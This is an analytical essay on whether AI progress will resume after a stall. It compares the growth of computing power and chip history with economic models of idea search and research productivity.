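# Whether AI progress resumes after plateaus: the search for new ideas compared with the growth of computing power

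## The argument that AI progress will resume after a stall

Since about 2019, AI progress has come largely from scaling, which means training models with more and more data and computing power. Scaling needs data, chips, electricity and money, all of which are limited. Some people expect a long halt in progress if scaling can no longer continue. Others expect a pause at most, because researchers still have many other methods to try. They cite computer chips, which kept improving for decades as one manufacturing technique after another reached its limit.

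A general stall is so far a hypothesis. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the findings of an expert panel that Stanford University convenes every five years. The panel found that new high-quality data are running short, that computing power for the largest models costs too much, and that the next phase will probably rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Yet the same panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions. Scaling up data and computing power is therefore getting harder, but results are still improving. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called a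 wall a "clear possibility" but a stall unlikely, as Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

### The premises

The argument for resumption has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every single method reaches a limit.
2. The number of untried methods is very large.
3. People keep searching among them.
4. Computer chips kept doubling in density for decades under these same conditions.
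5. So a stall in AI is temporary.

A stall, or plateau, is a period in which the best results on a fair measure stop improving or improve much more slowly than before. If the best score on an unchanged test is 40, 50 and 60 in three successive years, and then 61, 61 and 62 in the next three, the last three years are a plateau. The measure has to be fair because a score stuck at 99 out of 100 may only mean that the test is too easy to show further improvement. Rising scores can also mislead. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) objected that the quantities that improved with scale, such as accuracy in predicting words, do not amount to comprehension.

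The first premise describes an S-curve, in which a single method improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Vacuum tubes, the switches in early computers, followed one. Engineers shrank them until a smaller tube would no longer hold its vacuum, and then the transistor replaced them. Hardly anyone disputes that methods behave like this, but predicting when the curve will bend is much harder. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander collected forecasts that put the bend too early. Year after year, official forecasters wrongly expected the growth of solar power to level off. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to measurements of AI capability, and the next model released did not fit it.

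The second premise relies on the idea of a search space, the set of all methods and combinations of methods that researchers could try. A designer who faces thirty yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰ possible designs, more than a billion, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Real designs involve far more choices. The premise is therefore almost certainly true, but it is weaker than it looks because it concerns only how many methods exist, not how many of them are any good.

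Whether people keep searching depends on what they hope to gain, so a plateau can last even where better methods may exist. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engine raised it, ending with the ramjet, which reached a maximum of about 3,500 km/h. The record still stands because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor.

The argument's remaining evidence comes from chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so one million transistors become 32 million in ten years. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* recounts that Gordon Moore, later the chairman of Intel, made the original observation in 1965. The argument needs this premise to estimate how long a plateau will last, because a large search space and willing searchers don't provide a rate of progress.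 Chips may not be a good model for AI, however, since chipmakers needed ever more research effort to keep up the pace.

### Published statements of the argument

The best-known form of this argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used the word "paradigm" for a method such as shrinking transistors. He argued that a paradigm yields exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a fundamentally different approach takes over and the growth continues. He counted five paradigms in computing: the mechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census, machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide, but he did not think this would matter much.

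Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 well-known calculating machines, showing their speed per thousand dollars across the twentieth century. He estimated that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The chart shows that in one field, new methods arrived before the lack of them did lasting damage. It is weaker evidence for a general law, because Kurzweil chose a field in which new methods had kept replacing old ones, whereas a chart of airspeed would have levelled off.

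The premise of a large search space is most explicit in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), where a speaker, probably Kurzweil judging by the argument, said that "at least twenty paradigms" stood ready to replace Moore's law. He admitted that one could not tell in advance which would win, but his favourite was carbon nanotubes built in three dimensions. Edge's *The Singularity* gives the same history of vacuum tubes and transistors, and identifies the sixth paradigm as massively parallel computing in three dimensions. A list of twenty candidates is some reason to expect a successor, but little evidence of how soon one will be ready or whether it will improve as quickly as the method it replaces.

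Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, applied the comparison to AI in a column that the Taipei Times carried in November 2024. Press reports had just described disappointing gains from new models at OpenAI and Google. Olson accepted the reports but argued that technologies seldom stop improving for good. Her examples were Moore's law, which critics had regularly declared dead shortly before a manufacturing breakthrough revived it, and aircraft, which improved sharply when jets replaced propellers in the late 1950s. In AI, she saw a possible successor in OpenAI's o1, a model that takes extra time to work through several possibilities before it answers.

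Olson's aircraft example supports the argument less than the chip example does. She says passenger planes are only nominally faster than in the 1960s, although their fuel use, safety and cost have improved. In 1965, the many untried designs would have been a poor reason to expect planes to keep getting faster. Olson suggested that a plateau in AI capability might likewise turn developers towards other qualities such as safety. AI could keep changing in those ways even if capability, which is what most people are asking about, stayed on a lasting plateau.

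Instapundit's *Where's the Off Switch?* compares AI progress with Moore's law: "When one scaling regime saturates, engineers invent another." Alexander makes the boldest version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will resume from where it left off at the same rate.

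### How computing power and algorithms combine

Unlike chips, AI has two separate sources of improvement, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and their gains multiply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second supply 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds (about twelve days). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If reaching a certain test score took 9 × 10²³ operations with last year's methods and takes 3 × 10²³ with this year's, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

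Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer who triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency in a year has nine times the effective compute. The new model is as capable as one trained with the old methods on nine times the original compute. After a second such year, the factor is 81.

If algorithms stopped improving while training compute kept tripling each year, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of ninefold. Progress would continue at half its former rate, so two years would bring what one year used to. The AI100 panel is worried about the reverse case, in which training compute stops growing. To make up for that entirely, researchers would have to raise algorithmic efficiency ninefold a year instead of threefold. In an earlier study of the limits of computing power, the research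 centre CSET thought that better hardware and algorithms could keep AI advancing but were unlikely to offset such a slowdown in full.

### The opposing argument

Opponents can grant that the search space is vast and still argue that researchers find the easy ideas first. On this view, the remaining ideas are harder to find, more expensive to test or smaller in effect, so each further gain takes more work, however many ideas are left.

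The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, makes this argument using sorting algorithms as its example. Bubble sort dates from 1956 and quicksort from 1959, and improvements since then have been slight. To sort a million items, bubble sort makes up to 500 billion comparisons, while quicksort averages about 25 million, roughly 20,000 times fewer. There are infinitely many ways to write a sorting program, but no method that works by comparing items can average fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons, a mathematical limit about a quarter below quicksort's average.

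The sorting example proves that a huge search space can hold very little further gain. It is unknown whether AI resembles sorting, because nobody has established a comparable minimum for the computing power that intelligence requires. Carlini argues similarly in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that physical laws explain why a taller tower or a hot-air balloon will never reach the moon, but no known law of that sort limits language models. Readers of the forum post replied that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, so more efficient methods of learning must exist. The poster conceded that algorithms were the weakest part of the case, but suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, and doubted that forty years of work on neural networks would have missed a very large improvement.

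Drug discovery offers a competing analogy to chips. The same post cites "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the finding that new drugs have become exponentially harder to discover. This has happened even though chemists have an enormous space of molecules to search and strong reasons to search it. Anyone who reasons from chips to AI needs to explain why AI is more like chips than like drugs. The size of the search space can't be the explanation, since drug discovery has a large one too.

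Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that fields attract more researchers as they age, which roughly cancels the growing difficulty and keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers has risen exceptionally fast and that AI systems may soon join them. He accepts his opponents' main point, and his argument relies on a growing supply of research effort, whereas the simple argument relied on the number of untried methods. How fast that effort must grow depends on how many much better ideas remain to be found, a question that formal models of search are meant to make precise.

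### Three claims of increasing strength

"Temporary" covers three different forecasts, and the evidence for one is often offered in support of another.

The weakest version of the claim is that progress eventually resumes, and Olson's column requires only this version. No plateau can strictly refute it, because a breakthrough could always come the next year. A demonstrated limit close to present performance, like the one for sorting, would still count heavily against it. So would a plateau that lasted for decades while funding and the number of researchers stayed high. If the money and the researchers left during the plateau, as happened with airspeed, that would count against the premise that people keep searching, but it would reveal little about the search space.

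A stronger claim is that progress resumes at its former rate. One can test it by comparing how fast the same measure rises before and after the plateau. If an index rises ten points a year, stays flat for three years and then rises ten points a year again, the claim holds, though every later milestone arrives three years late. If the index rises only four points a year for several years after the plateau, despite at least as much effort, the claim is false, but the weaker claim that progress resumes is still true.

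Alexander holds this stronger view, and part of his case is Lindy's law, a rule for forecasting when little is known. Under this rule, someone should expect to wait about as long again as they have already waited. In the form that matches his figures, if *a* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before he wrote, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent. The rule also gives a median wait of nine years and a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27. It therefore can't justify expecting a pause of only a few months, which depends on Alexander's other assumption, that the laboratories already have the idea they will need. The arrival of o1 amid the reports of disappointing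 models in 2024 supports that assumption, but it is only one case.

The strongest claim is that AI progress can be as steady as the growth of computing power. New methods would then have to arrive so regularly that the gaps between them hardly show in the trend. Kurzweil makes a similar claim about computing with his succession of paradigms, but even there his doubling times fell from three years to one. For AI, a single plateau of several years on a fair measure, while computing power kept doubling, would refute the claim, even if a fast recovery followed. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* describes how computing power keeps getting cheaper during a plateau, so that a new method can use the accumulated surplus at once and progress can be explosive. Such a burst might bring AI back to its old trend line, but progress would be faster than before the plateau, not steady.

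Any such test requires defining "computing power" beforehand. The Fortune piece says Moore's law arguably slowed about a decade before 2025. Instapundit agrees that transistor scaling has slowed dramatically, but reports that the performance of AI supercomputers doubles every nine months. Both can be true because supercomputer performance also rises when people buy more chips. Kurzweil preferred speed per dollar, which excludes gains from buying more chips but includes gains from better computer design as well as smaller transistors. If people switch measures whenever the old one flattens, computing power and AI will both appear to advance steadily whatever happens.

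## How computer chips kept improving when single methods ran out

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, plateaued around 2004 and never returned to its old rate of growth. It had risen from about 740,000 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in its fastest in 2004, doubling roughly every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion. The number of transistors kept doubling, but engineers had to find ways other than raising clock speed to get more useful work out of them.

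### One limit after another

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were faster and used less power. A 1974 paper co-authored by Robert Dennard of IBM supplied the formula, as Merritt recounts in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for the chip designer Nvidia. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension and lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, C falls by a factor of 1.4, V² halves and f can rise by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, and the chip runs 1.4 times faster without getting hotter.

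The voltage could not keep falling because a transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. According to the technical guide *Transistor Advances*, these two obstacles forced engineers to trade power, speed and area against one another. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by the same amount while raising the clock speed doubles a chip's heat in every generation.

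Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds down and put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD brought dual-core processors to ordinary PCs in 2005. Extra cores speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 cores make it about 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. This limit has little effect on neural networks because they consist mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so AI developers moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores.

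Transistors leaked more current as they got shorter. In a flat transistor, the gate (the electrode that switches the current on and off) controls the current's path only from above. In 2011 Intel announced a design that raised the path into a thin fin, with the gate wrapped round three sides. In today's 2-nanometre generation, whose name no longer matches any dimension of the transistor, the gate surrounds the path on all sides. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, this improves control of the current but does not automatically make a chip faster.

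Printing such small shapes required a different kind of light. Chipmakers project a circuit pattern onto silicon, and the narrowest line they can print in one exposure is roughly

0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. For the ultraviolet light in use since the early 2000s (193 nanometres, with an aperture of up to 1.35), that comes to about 43 nanometres. Manufacturers went below it by exposing the same layer several times, which added cost. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 12 nanometres. It entered mass production around 2019, after some thirty years of research. Work on the successor had thus begun long before the old method ran out, and repeated exposures filled the gap while it was late.

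Memory became a limit as arithmetic sped up. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), reports in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* that the company's B200 chip performs 10¹⁶ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and reads 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. At those rates, the chip has to use each byte about 1,250 times to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even that reading speed depends on stacked memory, which GPU makers adopted in the mid-2010s. They stack memory chips and place the stacks inside the processor's package, where there is room for thousands of short connections.

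Memory on the processor has almost stopped shrinking. When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, moved from its 5-nanometre to its 3-nanometre process, it packed logic circuits 1.6 to 1.7 times more densely. Its memory cells shrank by 5 per cent in one version and not at all in another, as Bits&Chips reported in *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. The promised gain for the next generation is just under 20 per cent, according to the forum post *The pace of progress 4 years later*.

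Shrinking transistors had once given chips more transistors and more speed for no extra heat, and none of these methods restored that combination. They relieved different bottlenecks, and several were in development at the same time. The record is evidence that chips as a whole kept improving, but not that a new method restores the quantity that stalled.

### Where Nvidia's gains came from

The change that helped AI most was calculating with less precision. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64, a sixteenth as many. Neural networks still work with the rounded numbers, so designers could fit far more multipliers into the same chip area.

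Dally has estimated how much this and other changes contributed to the speed at which one Nvidia chip runs a trained model. His slides for NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) covered a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, and in 2024 he extended the estimate to a gain of about 5,000-fold over twelve years. The factors multiply, so the shares below are based on their logarithms.

| Source of gain | Ten years to 2023 | Share | Twelve years to 2024 | Share |
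|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger silicon area | none | 0% | 2× | 8% |

The instructions matter because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode each one as well as to carry it out. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a simple multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic. Sparsity means setting some of a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to zero so the chip can skip them.

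Manufacturing's small share, a factor of 2.5, seems to reflect the energy saved per operation rather than the growth in transistors, which rose from about 7 billion in the K20X, the oldest chip in Dally's comparison, to 80 billion in the H100 of 2022. Designers needed those extra transistors for the specialised circuits that the table lists under other headings. The totals also overstate the improvement, because they use peak speeds and count an operation on 4-bit numbers as equal to one on 32-bit numbers. Dally reports that efficiency rose 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, which implies that each chip now draws about four times as much power.

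The two largest sources cannot contribute as much again. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and halving its length twice more would leave a single bit. Removing all the remaining instruction overhead would save only about a fifth of the energy. Dally still expects roughly another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. In past cycles, new formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

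### Density, price and total capacity

Transistor density, performance per dollar and the world's total computing capacity have grown at very different rates and depend on different things.

Transistor density is the measure closest to Moore's law. Doubling every two years means growing 41 per cent a year, or 35 per cent in logarithms (ln 2 ÷ 2 = 0.35). *Transistor Advances* fits a growth rate of 42 per cent a year to the number of transistors per processor between 1970 and 2020.

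Current plans fall far short of that. The densest 2-nanometre logic holds about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, according to a TechInsights analysis cited by All About Industries. TSMC began producing its 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025 and plans the successor, A14, for 2028. In *An Innovation Pioneer*, TSMC promises more than 20 per cent higher logic density from A14, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* gives the increase as 1.23 times. In April, TSMC (2026) announced a further process, A13, which will save 6 per cent of area in 2029. Together these steps raise density by a factor of about 1.3 in four years, or 7 per cent a year, whereas Moore's law would have quadrupled it. The schedule can also slip. Another process, A16, has moved to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

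TSMC is partly making up for the slow shrinking of transistors by joining more chips in one package. It plans a package for 2028 with about ten large processor chips and 20 memory stacks. Such a package holds many more transistors, but the buyer pays for every additional chip.

Performance per dollar has done much better. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant dollars. The result grew about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent) from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it grew only 6 per cent a year, which would have looked like a plateau at the time, but it then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

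Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that only halves its precision and doubles its speed shows no gain, so the measure is a stricter test than Dally's. It still uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made. For comparison, *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling about every 2.5 years over an earlier period.

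Total AI computing capacity has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of all AI chips grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an Nvidia H100 count as 2.3 million. Growth has since slowed. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6 times over one year.

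| Curve | Earlier pace | Latest figure | Doubling time at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Doubling every 2 years | About 7% a year (TSMC's plans to 2029) | About 10 years |
| Performance per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 49% a year (2023 to 2025) | 1.7 years |
| Total AI capacity | 3.3 times a year from 2022 | 2.6 times in a year | About 9 months |

Moore's law accounts for less than a third of the growth in computing capacity. Growth of 3.3 times a year is 1.19 in natural logarithms. Transistor density growing at its historical pace would supply 0.35 of that, or 29 per cent, even if twice the transistors always did twice the arithmetic at the same price. Better design and higher spending have to supply the other 0.84, a factor of about 2.3 every year. At the pace TSMC now plans, density would supply only about 7 per cent of the latest growth.

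Computing power grows 2.5 times a year partly because performance per dollar improves and partly because spending rises. Performance per dollar improves about 49 per cent a year, which implies that spending grows about 68 per cent a year. This is close to the 70 per cent annual growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies that Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

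*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger machines, which now cost billions of dollars and contain more than 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance of leading machines doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13 months, so higher spending accounts for about 69 per cent of the growth (9 ÷ 13). The claim that AI could progress as steadily as total computing capacity therefore assumes that engineers will keep having ideas and that investors will keep putting in more money each year.

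### The research effort behind Moore's law

Even the steady doubling of density depended on rising inputs. The standard study is by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They begin with an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the percentage improvement per unit of research effort. If it stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep doubling chip density at the same rate forever, and 18 times as many researchers would make it grow 18 times as fast.

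To measure research effort, the economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. A firm that spends $50 million when that income is $100,000 has 500 "effective researchers", whether it buys labour or laboratory equipment. This method also gives less weight to less talented staff, as long as firms pay them less.

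Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on computer chips rose by a factor of 18, while transistor density kept growing at 35 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, an average of 6.8 per cent a year, and halved about every ten years. Density still grew around five times as fast as research effort, but AI research may not offer the same return.

The factor of 18 depends on which research counts. A narrow definition gives 8 and a broad one 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the firm's own growth, since it had only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the ideas. If useful effort grows only as the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, a case the economists also tested, the factor drops from 18 to about 9. Research productivity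 falls in every version. The journal version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the factor of 18.

New methods kept chips on their trend from 1971 to 2014, but only with a growing research effort. The effort needed for each doubling rose even though the period included multi-core chips, fin-shaped transistors and several generations of lithography. Bloom and colleagues also considered whether entirely new products might keep research productivity from falling in the economy as a whole. They found that American research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

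Critics accept the figures but dispute how productivity is measured. The economist Brad DeLong, responding to an earlier draft that put the factor at 25, objected that exponential growth is an odd thing to treat as normal. DeLong (2017) wrote in *Must-Read* that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. Doubling that density again adds 32 million times as much as the first doubling did, so he was not surprised that it took 25 times as many researchers. Measured by the absolute increase in density per researcher, productivity has risen enormously.

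The blogger behind Nintil suspected that Intel's enormous budget might explain the growth in effective researchers, so he recalculated it for TSMC and the equipment makers, leaving out firms that also design chips. The number of effective researchers still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. The original study found slower growth, 18-fold over 43 years, which is equivalent to less than fourfold over 20. He concluded that no plausible selection of firms gives constant productivity, but that the models that predict it may be wrong. Researchers also get better tools over time, and he had no good explanation for why problems should become harder faster than tools improve.

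Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea, as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, is a convenient one, and that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They use the definition to test an assumption of many standard growth theories, that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. They add that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century fit the definition, and that percentage growth is what matters for living standards.

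DeLong's objection is a good reason not to take the 6.8 per cent figure as evidence that chip researchers were running out of ideas. But it gives little support to the claim that AI progress will resume at its former rate, because that claim is about percentage growth. The 18-fold increase in the effort needed for a doubling is the relevant fact for anyone who needs the next one to arrive on time.

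### The limits on computing power in 2026

Chipmakers have candidates for the next methods, but the gains from each improvement are getting smaller. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a review of an industry conference, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts. When a gate is shorter than about 10 nanometres, electrons tunnel through the silicon even when the transistor is off. Sheets of other materials a few atoms thick would leak less, but growing good ones can take temperatures above 800°C, which makes them hard to build into a chip. These materials also work well for only one of the two transistor types that logic circuits need.

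The wires between transistors have a similar problem. Copper wires have higher resistance as they get thinner, partly because their protective linings take up a larger share of the width. Samsung has shown ruthenium wires with 46 per cent lower resistance, and the Belgian research centre imec has built ruthenium circuits with a spacing of 16 nanometres. That may be the narrowest spacing that even the newest extreme ultraviolet machines can practically print in a single exposure. Wong and colleagues still expect useful innovations over the next decade, including transistors stacked on top of one another, and note that the industry has often proved its doubters wrong.

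Packing transistors more densely may also stop making them cheaper. The industry analyst Hutcheson (2025) argued in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost per unit of wafer area is now rising faster than density. If a given area costs 30 per cent more and holds 20 per cent more transistors, each transistor costs about 8 per cent more. Moore's law, which Hutcheson understands as a promise of falling prices, then fails even though density is still rising.

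Power is a separate constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts before counting the rest of the data centre. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's total power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. OpenAI's power capacity tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and again to 1.9 in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Measured in logarithms, about 79 per cent of that growth came from using more electricity. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year for three more years, it would reach about 51 gigawatts.

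Manufacturing shortages held back production more immediately. In 2025 the bottlenecks for AI chips were stacked memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Wong and colleagues report that makers of flash memory, which stores data permanently, had no factory space to expand into. These makers could raise output only by upgrading existing lines, as SK Hynix did with a process that yields 44 per cent more memory per wafer. New factories can eventually relieve such shortages, whereas tunnelling is a physical limit. But the equipment to fill those factories may soon run short as well.

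Capital may be the hardest constraint to escape. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would depend more on borrowing or reserves.

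The leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025, and says they could run out of room to increase their share within a few years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did too. Even if performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

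A limit on spending would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it. If annual spending stayed flat and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, each year's purchases would still add 49 per cent more capacity than the previous year's. Because density is rising only about 7 per cent a year, that improvement would depend mainly on better chip design and lower prices.

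## What theories of search predict about plateaus

Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate, but a doubling took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. A simple model of search can produce both trends, and it predicts how often a field should stall. The model treats each idea that researchers try and evaluate as a random draw. The idea's quality comes from a fixed distribution and doesn't depend on earlier draws. Researchers use only the best idea they have found so far.

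Real research is more purposeful than this model, but the model is still useful because it separates three quantities that people who argue for resumption tend to merge: how many ideas exist, how fast people test them, and how good the best ones are.

### The best of N draws

If one draw falls below quality *x* with probability F(*x*), then all N draws fall below it with probability F(*x*)^N, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. How the best draw improves as N grows depends on the upper end of the distribution, called the tail.

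Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is a physical or mathematical maximum. N draws divide this range into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the best draw, so the expected best is N/(N + 1). This is 0.91 after ten draws and 0.999 after a thousand, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Sorting by comparison is in roughly this position, because quicksort already comes close to the proven minimum number of comparisons.

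In an exponential tail there is no maximum, but the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(−x), so each extra unit of quality is rarer by the same factor. Light bulbs that fail at random, with an average life of one year, follow this distribution. If N bulbs are burning, the first fails after 1/N years on average. The remaining bulbs are as good as new, so the next fails after a further 1/(N − 1) years, and so on until the last bulb, which takes another full year. The longest life out of N is therefore, on average,

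1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

Each doubling of the number of draws adds ln 2, or about 0.69, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

A power-law tail is heavier. The chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* is x^(−a), so outstanding ideas are less rare when the exponent *a* is smaller. About one in N ideas exceeds N^(1/a), the level at which x^(−a) = 1/N, and the best of N ideas grows in proportion to that level. With *a* = 2, trying four times as many ideas doubles the quality of the best one.

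| Number of draws | Expected best, uniform | Expected best, exponential | Expected best, power law with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

The size of the search space appears in none of these formulas, and it matters only once researchers begin to exhaust the space. Thirty yes-or-no choices give about a billion designs. If the quality of those designs had an exponential tail, the best would score about 21 on average, and the best of a million draws would score about two-thirds of that. Sixty choices would give a billion times as many designs, but the best would score only about 42. Unless the tail is heavy, then, having a vast number of untried methods adds little to the argument that progress will resume.

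### Steady growth from a heavy tail

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum used draws of this kind to explain a puzzle about patents. American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, although industry employed far more researchers by 1985 and productivity kept growing. Kortum proposed that a patent is a record, meaning a draw that beats every earlier one. Records get harder to find as the best technique improves, so producing a constant number of patents takes a growing number of researchers.

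An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), derives the exact relation. The number of patents per year is proportional to new research divided by all past research. For example, 100 units of new research after 1,000 past units yield as many patents as 200 after 2,000. If research grows by a constant percentage each year, the accumulated total eventually grows at the same rate, so the number of patents per year stays level. This result holds for any shape of the distribution's tail.

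Productivity growth does depend on the tail. A constant number of patents produces constant percentage growth only if the average patent improves the technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. Kortum proved that only the power law, which economists call the Pareto distribution, has this property. With *a* = 2, a quarter of records at least double the previous best, whether that was 10 or 10,000. With an exponential tail, a record at least doubles a previous best of 2 about 14 per cent of the time, but a previous best of 10 only once in 22,000 times.

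With a power-law tail, the quality of the best technique grows at the growth rate of total draws divided by the tail exponent, *a*. If total draws grow by 6 per cent a year and *a* is 2, quality grows by about 3 per cent a year. With an exponential tail, the same growth in draws adds a fixed amount to quality each year, so percentage growth falls over time. Progress can therefore resume at its former rate only if the tail is heavy and the number of draws keeps growing.

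Kortum attributed the growth in researchers to a growing population. A bigger economy makes each record more valuable, which compensates inventors as records get harder to find. In the 1994 version, if the population stops growing, eventually nobody chooses to do research and productivity stops rising. So the model also gives a reason people might stop searching while better ideas still exist, as they did with airspeed.

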